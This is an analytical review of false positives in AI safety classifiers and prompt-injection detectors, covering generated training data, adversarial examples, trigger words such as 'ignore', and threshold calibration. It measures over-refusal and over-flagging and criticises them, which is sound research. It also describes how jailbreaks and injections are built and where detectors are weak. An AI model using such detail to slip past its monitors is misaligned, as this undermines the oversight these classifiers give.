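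| 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry | Classifiers blocked another 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions in MMLU | 1.50% flagged |
| Chemistry questions in GPQA | 26.05% flagged |

The rise in refusals on Claude.ai was about 19 conversations, which Anthropic's announcement describes as not statistically significant. That test treats the refusal rates with and without classifiers as coming from separate samples. If the team ran the same conversations both ways and the classifiers only added refusals, then they caused the extra refusals, and the true rate of added refusals is probably between 0.2% and 0.6%.

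The team had Claude pick out WildChat conversations that asked for information about chemistry. Claude refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The selection prompt did not exclude harmful conversations, so some of the 34 that the classifiers blocked may have been blocked correctly. The 3.4% is therefore an upper estimate of the false positives that the classifiers added.

An overall rate is an average weighted by how common each kind of conversation is:

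overall rate = (share of group 1 × rate for group 1) + (share of group 2 × rate for group 2) + …

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about chemistry as hard as GPQA's, and the classifiers block 26% of these. Those blocks add 0.026 percentage points to the overall block rate. If Anthropic eliminated them, the total would fall from 0.38% to about 0.35%, a change too small to notice in a sample of 5,000.

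The chemists would notice the blocks, because if each question has an independent 26% chance of being blocked, someone who asks ten has a 95% chance of at least one block. That chance falls to 29% if the block rate is 3.4%, and to about 4% if it is 0.38%. The 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues report for a later system is also an average over all traffic, so its flags could be concentrated in the same way.

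Many of the extra refusals probably came from subjects other than chemistry. If Claude.ai's chemistry conversations were blocked at the WildChat rate of 3.4%, they would need to make up about 11% of all conversations to explain the entire rise of 0.38 percentage points. The real share is probably much lower. The rule about ciphers and invented languages may have caused some of the other refusals.

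### Is it the size of the model or a gap in the rules?

Sharma and colleagues attribute the high false-positive rate on GPQA mainly to the limited ability of a small classifier, which may not understand advanced chemistry well enough to recognise it as harmless. As evidence, they compared classifiers of different sizes, with thresholds set so that each caught the same share of jailbreaks. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer questions from both MMLU and GPQA. In a related test of five model sizes with the same amount of training data, larger classifiers caught more jailbreaks at the same limit on false positives.

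However, the classifiers in the comparison on chemistry questions caught only 20% of attacks, while the finished system blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts. A classifier that catches so few attacks can use a much higher threshold. The trend may continue at lower thresholds, but the experiment doesn't test that.

Another explanation lies in the rules. The harmless chemistry list mostly covers everyday products, school lessons and general explanations of industry. It mentions a few advanced subjects, such as nanomaterials and spectroscopy, but has no entry for graduate-level synthesis problems. The harmful list names chemical synthesis and purification. A detailed question about a reaction could therefore resemble the harmful examples more than the harmless ones, even if the classifier interpreted the chemistry correctly.

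Both explanations could be right. Adding a rule for graduate-level chemistry and retraining at the same size would show how much of the 26% comes from the missing rule. Unlike using a larger model, this wouldn't increase the computing needed for every conversation. The team had already moved from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the smaller Haiku to save computing, but the classifiers still added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the chatbot.

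### When generated data made OpenAI's classifier worse

In 2022, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI tried a simpler method. They had GPT-3 write about twice as many examples as their existing labelled training set contained, and they labelled each one based on its prompt, without checking whether GPT-3 had written what they wanted. Some prompts described the kind of text they wanted, and the new text received the label the prompt had asked for. Other prompts contained several existing examples. When those were all harmful or all safe, the new text received the same label.

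Training on the mixture made the classifier worse. The team suspects that wrong labels were the cause, and notes that earlier studies with better results had started with very few labelled examples. OpenAI already had a large, carefully labelled set. The paper gives no figures for this experiment and doesn't report whether false positives or misses increased.

This kind of error could plausibly cause false positives. Suppose a developer requests 100,000 harmful texts about self-harm, and the model writes something harmless in 10% of cases, such as a story about recovery. The training set then has 10,000 harmless texts about self-harm labeled "harmful". The opposite mistake, writing encouragement to self-harm when asked for something harmless, is probably rarer.

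*Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), which describes software for turning policies into training data, similarly warns that a model told only to write "unsafe" examples produces text that reflects its own safety training instead of the developer's policy. The paper adds that careless generation often produces harmless examples that are too easy, and that training on them leads to over-refusal.

OpenAI's other experience with GPT-3 suggests that the labelling was the problem. When GPT-3 wrote text for rare kinds of harm and annotators labelled it, the text clearly improved the classifier. The text that made the classifier worse took its labels from the prompts instead. The amounts of text also differed, though, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

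### Testing the labels

In a more recent experiment that isolates label checking, Mazza and Levi (2026, *BARRED*) trained small classifiers for custom policies, such as whether a text gives health advice, on 1,000 generated examples per policy. For each example, GPT-5-mini received a label and then wrote a difficult case to match it. Another copy of the model argued for the label while two others judged the case over up to two rounds. The example entered the training set only if both judges agreed with the label. Otherwise, the copy that wrote it revised it using their objections.

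| How the team checked examples | Accuracy on human-labelled test | Accuracy on generated test |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| No check | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| One model revised its own work | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Without a reliable check, the classifier was barely better than chance on the human-labelled test. The effect may be unusually large because the method generates borderline cases, which a generator is most likely to mislabel. Accuracy combines false positives and false negatives, so the table doesn't show the change in false positives.

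The gap between the two columns shows that testing only on generated text can underestimate a classifier's error rate. A developer who did this would expect one error in 100 from the best classifier, but it made 15 on the human-labelled texts.

### Fence, and what a better F1 can hide

*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) combined generated and real data for classifiers in two internal applications at JPMorgan. One classifier had to catch off-topic questions to a cash-management chatbot. The other had to catch prompt injection, text intended to override a system's instructions, in queries to a search engine for financial reports. The harmless examples came from real user queries, and a language model wrote the harmful ones from a description of the policy.

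To make the generated queries realistic, the team had a second model try to distinguish them from real ones and explain each choice. A third model used these explanations to improve the generator's instructions. The team compared text from the full process with text from a single pass through the generator, testing both on real queries with human labels.

Lakara and colleagues report accuracy and macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless items. For the off-topic classifier, those two figures and the size of the test (154 harmless and 46 off-topic queries) are enough to estimate the errors in the last two columns.

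| Off-topic classifier | Macro F1 | Accuracy | Estimated FPR | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.44 | 0.77 | About 0% | About 100% |
| Trained on single-pass text | 0.45 | 0.73 | About 7% | About 95% |
| Trained on text from the full process | 0.66 | 0.76 | About 15% | About 50% |

The full process improved the classifier mainly by helping it catch more off-topic questions, but false positives roughly doubled. These estimates are rough because the test is small. Someone who read only the F1 scores might assume that both kinds of error fell. For prompt injection, macro F1 rose from 0.86 to 0.92, but the rounded figures for the better version are consistent with any false positive rate from zero to about 7%.

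Reliance on synthetic style could explain the pattern here too, because every harmful training example was synthetic and every harmless one was real. A classifier that relied on style would miss most off-topic real queries, as the single-pass version did. More realistic generated text makes style less useful, so the classifier has to rely more on content, and it may also start to flag real questions that resemble the generated ones.

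Lakara and colleagues saw this confusion in another part of their system. At first, they also let the process rewrite the instructions of the model that distinguished real from synthetic text. Within one round, the instructions equated "real" with "safe" and "synthetic" with "harmful". The team then stopped letting the process change those instructions.

### Generating both sides of the boundary

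One remedy is to generate harmless examples in the same way as harmful ones. In *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), the generator writes each risky example together with a harmless one that shares its wording. *HaloGuard 1.0* divides its rules into 2,940 narrow topics and gives each harmful topic a harmless counterpart. The counterpart to arson, for example, includes fire investigation, which uses words such as "accelerant" and "ignition point". Both the harmful and the harmless examples imitate the style of real prompts.

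Of the 1.26 million examples, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17% cover ordinary subjects such as education and programming. The harmless examples near a harmful topic are meant to prevent errors like those on GPQA, while the ordinary examples are meant to prevent flags on everyday requests with an unusual format or tone.

An early version of HaloGuard was trained with translations of only the harmful examples. The classifier then treated any non-Latin script as a sign of harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Translating the harmless examples as well corrected the imbalance. Anthropic's method also uses translation and jailbreak techniques to vary its examples, so it would need the same balance. If only harmful prompts appeared in French or as role-play, the classifier would learn to treat either one as a sign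 of harm.

Across seven public tests, the smaller HaloGuard model had an average FPR of 4.3% and missed 9.5% of harmful prompts. For the larger model, the paper gives an FPR of 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another. The developers didn't retrain without the paired examples, so the scores don't show how much the pairs contributed. The style examples also included prompts from the training portions of several of the test datasets, which may have improved the scores.

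### Why the results differ

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave generated text the label that its instructions called for, so this practice alone doesn't explain why Anthropic succeeded and OpenAI failed. The text has to match the label, and Anthropic had several advantages here. Its generator was trained not to refuse or soften harmful requests, another model removed the remaining refusals, and by 2025 language models followed instructions much better than GPT-3 had. Anthropic's policy was also narrower. It is easier to judge whether a text explains how to make a nerve agent than whether it is hateful, so a generator should make fewer mistakes.

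The value of generated data also depends on what data the developer already has. OpenAI was adding uncertain labels to a large set of good ones, so the additions could improve the classifier only a little but could harm it a lot. A company with a new policy and no examples may benefit even from imperfect text, as JPMorgan did.

None of these experiments varies label quality alone and reports the FPR. Mazza and Levi come closest, but they report only accuracy. Anthropic's experiments control the FPR but change the topics and the amount of data together. The evidence is therefore stronger for generating harmless examples from explicit rules than for any particular way of checking those examples.

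## Do adversarial examples make a classifier flag more harmless text?

Adversarial examples can make a classifier flag more harmless text if the training data contain too few harmless examples with the same disguise or wording. In the clearest published experiment, adding 435 attacks to a detector's training data raised the share of difficult harmless prompts it flagged from 25% to 36%. Adding 1,000 harmless texts built around words the detector weighted too heavily cut the share to 13%. Other tests suggest that adding such texts helps much less with harmless prompts from a different source.

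### Why a disguise can become a sign of harm

Most adversarial examples combine a harmful request with an unusual form, such as role-play. If few harmless examples share that form, the classifier can learn to treat the form itself as a sign of harm, just as it can with a single word.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 harmful prompts, 4,000 of them written as role-play, and 10,000 harmless prompts, only 100 of them role-play. Nearly 98% of the role-play prompts are harmful, compared with 38% of the rest. A classifier trained on this set would probably give a high harm score to a novelist's request for a scene between two smugglers, whatever the scene contains. To lower the role-play share to 38%, the developer would need 6,600 harmless role-play prompts.

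Balancing harmful and harmless role-play prompts makes the role-play form uninformative only if the other prompts are balanced too. In WildGuard's dataset, almost exactly half of the disguised prompts are harmful, compared with 58% of the others, so a disguise is a weak sign that a prompt is harmless. A disguise can instead become a sign of harm when a developer retrains a deployed classifier against a newly reported bypass, because the first examples of the bypass are usually all harmful.

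Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, state the condition for such a shortcut formally. They write φ(x) for a surface feature of a prompt, such as a word or its position, and z for the label "attack" or "benign". A model can learn the shortcut when

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. In the role-play example, the label carries one bit, and knowing whether a prompt is role-play reveals about 0.2 of it. With 6,600 harmless role-play prompts, it would reveal nothing.

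The inequality makes sense if "intent" means only what the model can work out from the text. If it means the writer's actual intent, the inequality can't hold when the labels are correct, because intent then determines the label completely and no surface feature can predict it better. Words are easier to recognise than intentions, so a classifier tends to learn to rely on words first.

### Anthropic's automatically generated attacks

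Sharma and colleagues had a language model write attacks on a chatbot. They counted an attack as successful if other models judged that the chatbot had complied and that its answer was harmful. When they trained classifiers on all the successful attacks, the classifiers refused too many harmless requests.

Many of these attacks had failed to get an answer to the harmful question behind them. The researchers describe such examples as noise that made the classifiers worse. One plausible reason is that the prompts had lost part of the harmful request, so the text labeled "harmful" was mostly the wording meant to disguise it.

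In response, the team kept an attack only if the chatbot's answer overlapped enough with the answer a model without safeguards gave to the original question. It also added a nearly equal number of harmless questions about the same dangerous subjects, such as what sarin gas is or whether international law bans chemical weapons.

The attacks and harmless questions, in about equal numbers, together usually made up less than 2% of the training samples. The paper gives no refusal rates for the classifiers before and after these changes, so the size of the improvement and the contribution of each change are unknown.

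The team found that this data improved the prototype classifiers that outside attackers tested. It left the data out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers because the harmless questions were too close to the forbidden categories. The questions may also have been less useful there because those classifiers already had an explicit list of harmless chemistry topics.

### How close should a hard negative be?

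A hard negative should be clearly harmless, even if it closely resembles harmful text. "What is sarin gas?" is clearly harmless because the answer is in any encyclopaedia. A longer conversation that starts with the same question could drift towards how people make or use the gas, and the label "harmless" might then be wrong. Anthropic's system generated both single questions and longer conversations, but the paper doesn't report which caused the problem.

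Even when the labels are correct, the distinction between harmful and harmless text can be too subtle for a particular classifier to learn. Suppose a classifier can't distinguish 600 harmful chemistry questions from 400 harmless ones. It minimizes its training error by giving all 1,000 a score of 60%. With a threshold of 50%, it flags all 400 harmless questions, and with a threshold of 70%, it misses all 600 harmful ones. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, although a more capable model might find a difference. How similar the harmful and harmless examples should be therefore depends on the classifier as well as the policy.

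### The NotInject test

Adversarial data most clearly causes over-flagging in detectors for prompt injections, such as commands hidden in a web page that an AI agent reads, because many injections use the same few words. Attacks often contain "ignore", for example, but a programmer might also use it to ask whether a warning is safe to ignore.

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test called NotInject from such words:

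1. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, then picked out words that ranked much higher among the attacks.
2. GPT-4o-mini removed irrelevant words, and three people with security expertise rated the rest. This left 113 trigger words.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless prompts, of which 113 contain one trigger word, 113 contain two and 113 contain three.
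4. The model checked the prompts for anything resembling an injection, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

Every item is harmless, so the share a classifier flags is its false positive rate (FPR). The table also includes results on other harmless prompts and on attacks, both from existing benchmarks.

| Model | NotInject: flagged | Other harmless prompts: flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
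| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

Prompt Guard, Deepset and Fmops also flagged about two-thirds or more of the other harmless prompts, so trigger words can't explain most of their false positives. Trigger words better explain ProtectAI v2's false positives, because its FPR was three times as high on NotInject as on the other harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3, which its developers built to recognise harmful content rather than injections, flagged just one NotInject prompt but caught few attacks.

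### Do the trigger words cause the flags?

A higher false positive rate on NotInject could also come from the style or subject of the prompts. Li, Yu and colleagues tested this by removing the trigger words from the 113 prompts that contain three.

| Detector | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
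| Fmops | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The words accounted for most of the flags from Prompt Guard 2 and more than half of those from ProtectAI v2. They made little difference to Fmops and almost none to Deepset, which flagged most of the prompts with or without them. Deleting words can leave an odd sentence, and a detector might flag it for that reason, so the test may understate the effect.

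Lakera Guard flagged 66 of these 113 prompts in 2026, but only 42 of the full 339 in 2024. Lakera may have changed its commercial service in between, or the two teams may have used different settings.

The paper also says that inserting a single trigger word raises refusals by up to 50%. But that number comes from a table that compares two different sets of prompts, and each prompt in the second set has three trigger words. The removal test is stronger evidence because it compares versions of the same prompts.

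Models can also learn to use a question's position in the prompt as a cue for refusing it. Li, Yu and colleagues tested chat models trained to resist prompt injections on prompts that contained two harmless exam questions. After one form of this training, Llama 3 refused 6% of the questions that came first and 90% of those that came second. Without the training, it refused 4% of the questions that came second. Part of this may be intended, since the training teaches a model to put its main instructions ahead of any attached material. Still, the result suggests that removing suspicious words from the training data wouldn't remove every shortcut.

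### General-purpose guards on the same prompts

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran NotInject on eight guard models that cover harmful content in general.

| Guard | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
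| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These rates are far below those of most injection detectors, which fits the training-data explanation because a word such as "ignore" has little connection with hate speech or weapons. A low rate here is little evidence of how a guard treats words that are common in its own harmful examples, such as "kill".

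Granite Guardian's flags rose from 2 of 113 prompts to 12, which is unlikely to be chance. The other guards' flags rose by at most four prompts. Prompts with three trigger words may also be longer or stranger than those with one, so the number of trigger words may not be the only cause.

LLaDA-Guard, the researchers' own model, estimates how well the text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe" and picks the better fit, instead of predicting a label from the text. The researchers argue that this forces the model to consider every word. They trained it on examples from WildGuard's data and Aegis 2.0. WildGuard itself flagged five NotInject prompts, but a gap of five prompts is weak evidence for the method because the two models also differ in their base model and the rest of their training data.

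### Training on the words a detector overweights

Li and Liu also trained their own detector, InjecGuard, and used its mistakes to write new harmless examples. They first trained it on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, then tested it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so the detector was giving too much weight to any token it flagged.

GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless texts containing random combinations of one, two or three of these tokens. The researchers added these texts to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. Their search is simpler than OpenAI's for suspicious fragments, but it can't find phrases whose words are harmless separately.

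The injections included 435 that GPT-4o-mini wrote in under-represented formats such as emails and spreadsheet files. The researchers trained versions with and without each addition, so they could measure the separate effects of the new attacks and the new harmless texts.

| Training data | NotInject: flagged | Other harmless prompts: flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic set | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
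| With 435 more attacks | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| With 1,000 harmless texts | 10.6% | 15.3% | 71.6% |
| With both | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Adding the extra attacks, which made up less than 1% of the training data, raised the number of flagged NotInject prompts from 84 to 121. The detector flagged fewer of the other harmless prompts, so it probably had not simply become stricter. This is the most direct evidence that adversarial examples can increase false positives on a recognisable kind of harmless text while improving results elsewhere.

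Retraining the detector from the beginning with the harmless texts then reduced the number of flagged prompts from 121 to 43, and the detector caught slightly more attacks. Changing the threshold alone couldn't have done both. When the researchers only continued training the existing detector with the new texts, it still flagged 108 prompts. A general method for discouraging shortcuts lowered the share of NotInject prompts flagged almost as much, to 13.3%, but the share of attacks caught fell from 76.0% to 65.5%.

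Some of the gain could come from the extra data alone, because the researchers didn't test adding 1,000 random harmless texts, although Dixon and colleagues found no such benefit on Wikipedia. The drop in false positives on NotInject may also partly reflect a shared style. The detector never saw the NotInject prompts, but GPT-4o-mini wrote both those prompts and the new training texts, using one to three suspicious words in each. The smaller drop on the other harmless prompts, from 18.6% to 14.3%, is better evidence of a general improvement.

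*PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the published version, renamed the detector and reported a 30.4% lead over the best earlier model. The first version reported 30.8%, a relative gain in accuracy averaged over the three tests. In percentage points, the lead was 19.7 over ProtectAI v2 and 6.3 over the commercial Lakera Guard.

### Does the repair work on other people's prompts?

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how adding hard negatives to the training data affected false positives on two kinds of harmless prompts. Some were curated to resemble injections, while others came from public collections and were about security. The hard negatives nearly eliminated false positives on the curated prompts, but most of the false positives on the public prompts remained. Adding more of the same hard negatives didn't close the gap.

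Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem either. The researchers wanted an F1 of at least 0.95 on ordinary test data and an FPR of at most 10% on the public prompts, which were deliberately difficult. None of their three detectors met both targets at any threshold. Even at the most favourable setting, the average FPR on the public prompts was between 23% and 28%, depending on the detector.

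Shire and Kim traced most of the errors to text structured like an injection. The source of the text had a smaller, separate effect. They didn't train on hard negatives drawn from the same public collections. Such examples might work better, as real user prompts did for ToxicChat, but this hasn't been tested.

A test made by the same process as the training data would not reveal these errors, as in Mazza and Levi's experiment. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) report that a detector trained on generated examples with realistic context had far fewer false positives and misses on their own datasets. They also report good results on outside benchmarks, which matter more here. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examines the same problem for attacks by searching detectors' training data for text from the benchmarks used to test those detectors.

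### Generating harmful and harmless examples in pairs

*SingGuard-NSFA* describes Ant Group's guard for AI agents, whose data paired risky examples with harmless ones from the start. The developers defined 185 kinds of risk and had 74 open models write pairs for each. In the harmless example, a user might ask the chatbot to ignore the last question and start a new topic.

A second model labelled each example without relying on the intended label, and the developers discarded any example where the two labels disagreed. A larger model later repeated the check. These checks address the problem Anthropic encountered, since a harmless example that is too close to the forbidden content is likely to fail one of them. The developers removed near-duplicates only within the risky group and within the harmless group, so that the closest pairs of risky and harmless examples stayed in the data.

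The fast version of the guard has a separate small classifier for each broad type of risk. In each classifier's training set, hard negatives can't outnumber risky examples, and the remaining harmless examples are a mixture of other risks and ordinary text. The training set for prompt injection has 106,265 risky examples, 88,400 hard negatives, 99,724 examples of other risks and 115,197 ordinary harmless texts. Anthropic's harmless rules cover the same three types of harmless example, with harmless chemistry as the hard negatives.

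The three main ablation experiments can't show whether pairing reduces false positives, because none of them removes the paired harmless examples. The test results allow a rough comparison with other guards. The false positive rates below are estimated from the precision and recall given in the paper. One test uses pairs made by a process similar to the one used for the training data, and the other adapts prompts from five public benchmarks.

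| Guard | Own test: caught | Own test: FPR | Public prompts: caught | Public prompts: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-NSFA 9B | 98.6% | 4% | 97.6% | 33% |
| WildGuard | 51.8% | 1% | 57.8% | 39% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 52.5% | 2% | 87.0% | 51% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 11.9% | 2% | 24.9% | 3% |

SingGuard-NSFA's false positive rate was about eight times as high on the public prompts as on its own test. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 also flagged many of the public prompts, so the prompts must be difficult, and some may be mislabelled. Most are translations of only 562 original prompts. Even so, the gap is similar to the one Shire and Kim found.

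In another experiment, the developers left Llama Guard 3 unchanged and trained new classifiers on its internal activations, using their own data with the paired examples. On their own test, the share of risky prompts caught rose from 52.5% to 94.1%, but the estimated FPR rose from 2% to 23%. Much of this increase came from greater strictness, since the system flagged a prompt if any of the five new classifiers gave it a score above 50%. Training on paired examples therefore doesn't guarantee a low FPR, even on a test made much like the training data.

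## How do labels and the share of harmful examples move the line?

Changing the share of harmful examples in the training data raises or lowers all of a classifier's scores together, and an operator can undo this by changing the threshold. Labels change the scores of particular kinds of text. If annotators mark questions about poisonous plants as harmful, the classifier learns to flag those questions, and a threshold high enough to let them through would also miss harmful text with similar scores. A measured false positive may also reflect a wrong or disputed label instead of a classifier error.

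### How the class share shifts every score

Suppose a share π of the training examples is harmful. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a text x is harmful are the sum of two terms:

log [P(harmful | x) / P(harmless | x)] = log [P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless)] + log [π / (1 − π)]

The first term on the right is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common such a text is among harmful examples than among harmless ones. The second term depends only on the share of examples that are harmful. It is zero if that share is 50% and about −6.9 if it is 0.1%.

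A calibrated model's scores match how often items are harmful in data like its training data, so 70% of the items it scores at 0.7 are harmful. If a text is equally common among harmful and harmless examples, a calibrated model trained on data that is half harmful gives it a score of 0.5. On a service where 0.1% of prompts are harmful, the same text has a 0.1% probability of being harmful.

| Score from a model trained on half harmful data | True probability of harm at a base rate of 0.1% |
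|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 91% |

An operator who wants to flag only text that is more likely harmful than not therefore needs a threshold of 0.999 instead of 0.5. An operator who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false positive should flag any text whose true probability of being harmful is above 1%, which means a threshold of about 0.91.

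The alternative is to correct the scores and keep the threshold:

corrected odds = model's odds × [π(use) / (1 − π(use))] × [(1 − π(training)) / π(training)]

Both methods give the same decisions, and both assume that the harmful and harmless texts a classifier receives in use resemble the harmful and harmless texts in its training set, respectively. This assumption often fails on real traffic, because most harmless prompts are more ordinary than the hard negatives in a training set. Choosing the threshold on real harmless traffic therefore works better than relying on the formula alone.

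Neither method removes a learned shortcut. In the earlier example, the word "gay" multiplied the odds of toxicity by 13.5. Suppose a harmless comment has a likelihood ratio of 13.5 only because it contains that word, and a subtle insult has a ratio of 10. The correction divides both by 999, so the harmless comment still scores higher. Any threshold low enough to catch the insult also flags the harmless comment.

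### What happened when developers changed the mix

Giving harmful examples more weight in training has much the same effect as adding more of them. One ablation in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* removed this extra weight from a small classifier's training. The classifier's false positive rate (FPR) fell by almost half, from 16.7% to 9.0%, and so did its recall, from 48.7% to 26.0%. The paper rightly doesn't count the lower FPR as an improvement, because the classifier had become less likely to flag anything, harmful or not.

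Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, compared two shares of harmful examples while adapting Llama Guard 3 8B to the language people use in Taiwan. One training set was 7.2% harmful, close to the share in ToxicChat, and the other was balanced. The model trained on the 7.2% set had higher precision and a lower FPR but slightly lower recall, as the formula predicts. Its area under the precision-recall curve was also slightly better. A uniform shift in scores can't change that area, so the mix must also have slightly affected how the model ranked examples.

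The finished model's FPR was 3.7 percentage points (94.9%) lower than the strongest competitor's, which implies rates of about 0.2% and 3.9%. The share of harmful examples probably explains only part of this difference. The training data also contained Taiwanese slang and political terms, and the annotators marked a prompt as harmful only if a guard should block it outright, leaving merely sensitive prompts to the chat model.

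Developers can also reduce the effect of the mix of safe and unsafe examples by weighting the examples during training. *StepGuard* (2026), which describes a guard for the individual steps of AI agents, varied this mix during reinforcement learning. F1 changed by 1.92 points under the standard method, but by only 0.74 points when the researchers weighted the examples to offset differences in class counts.

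### How Qwen3Guard finds borderline text

Alibaba's Qwen team found borderline examples by using how the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples affects a model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes preliminary experiments in which doubling the proportion of safe examples made a model more permissive than one trained on balanced data. By the formula above, going from a 1:1 to a 2:1 ratio of safe to unsafe examples halves the odds of harm, so items that the balanced model scored between 50% and 67% would fall below 50%.

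The team built the label "Controversial" in four steps:

1. It split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. It trained two models on half A, one with extra safe examples and the other with extra unsafe ones.
3. Both models labelled half B. If they disagreed about an item, the item became "Controversial".
4. The team then swapped the halves, so that models trained on B labelled A.

The report calls the model with extra safe examples "strict" and describes it as more likely to answer "unsafe". That contradicts the preliminary experiments and the formula, so the two names are probably swapped. A swap wouldn't affect the final labels, because a disagreement between the models counts the same whichever one is stricter.

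The original labels came partly from people and partly from votes among several Qwen models, which reached an F1 above 0.9 against a small human-labelled set. To discourage shortcuts, the team generated harmful and harmless prompts with the same structure, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". After adding the controversial label, they used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct labelling errors. This raised average F1 on prompts by about 0.5 points in strict mode and 1.1 points in loose mode.

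When the two models disagree about an item, it is near their decision boundary. It may be there because people would also disagree about it, or because its language or subject was rare in the models' training data. The "Controversial" label is therefore only a rough measure of whether people would disagree.

### Strict and loose modes

The operator treats controversial items as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for the largest Qwen3Guard model on English prompts.

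| Test | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation test | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuard's test | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Strict and loose mode have almost identical average scores, but their scores on single tests differ by up to 15 points. Loose mode works better on ToxicChat and OpenAI's test, whose annotators were more permissive, and strict mode works better on Aegis.

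Switching from strict to loose mode can only remove flags, so recall can't rise, and any increase in F1 must come from removing false positives. On the ToxicChat test set, which has 362 harmful and 2,491 harmless prompts, F1 rises from 68.9 to 82.8. That requires at least about 125 fewer false positives, which lowers the false positive rate by at least about 5 percentage points.

The model's reported average of 90.0 uses the score from the better mode on each test. An operator has to choose a mode without knowing which will score better. With either mode fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0 on the same tests.

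The team also trained the middle-sized model without the controversial label. It scored 71.1 on ToxicChat, where the version with the label scored 66.2 in one mode and 80.9 in the other. On Aegis it scored 86.1, between the other version's 90.9 in strict mode and 75.3 in loose mode. A model with only two labels allows only one compromise between the strict and loose policies.

The modes differ more on users' prompts than on chatbots' answers. The Qwen team suggests that some datasets label a borderline prompt safe because the chatbot may still answer it safely, while others label it unsafe to stop the problem early. Under the second approach, flagging a borderline prompt is correct even if the answer would have been harmless.

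### Two versions of Aegis Guard

Annotators of Nvidia's Aegis datasets could mark ambiguous items as "Needs Caution". The first Aegis Guard came in two versions, a defensive one that counts these items as unsafe and a permissive one that counts them as safe. Rao and colleagues tested both in 2024.

| Test (F1, in percent) | Defensive | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation test | 67.5 | 74.7 |
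| ToxicChat | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| Aegis | 84.8 | 82.9 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| HarmBench | 77.7 | 70.5 |
| Average | 80.0 | 80.0 |

One decision about ambiguous labels raised the defensive version's score on HarmBench by 7.2 points and lowered its score on OpenAI's test by the same amount, compared with the other version. The two versions have equal average scores, and Qwen3Guard's two modes have nearly equal ones. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so the defensive version's higher score there means only that it caught more of them.

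The effect on users was much larger than one would expect from these averages. In the filter test described earlier, the defensive version caused more than four times as many refusals of harmless requests as the permissive one, but let through fewer than half as many harmful requests.

### Can a threshold turn a strict classifier into a loose one?

In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single score is enough to apply policies of different strictness just by moving the line between safe and unsafe. They used FlexBench, a set of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 answers that people sorted into five levels of severity. The strict policy treats only benign items as safe. The moderate policy also allows items of low severity, and the loose policy allows moderate severity too.

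Although the researchers chose a separate threshold for each policy, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one. The F1 of another guard, BingoGuard, varied by 15.7% between its best and worst policies.

Part of Qwen3Guard's drop occurs because F1 depends on the share of harmful items. Half of the items in FlexBench are benign and the rest are spread equally over the other four levels, so 50% of items are harmful under the strict policy but only 25% under the loose one. A classifier with 90% recall and an FPR of 10% under both policies would have an F1 of 0.90 under the strict policy and 0.82 under the loose one, even though its error rates are the same.

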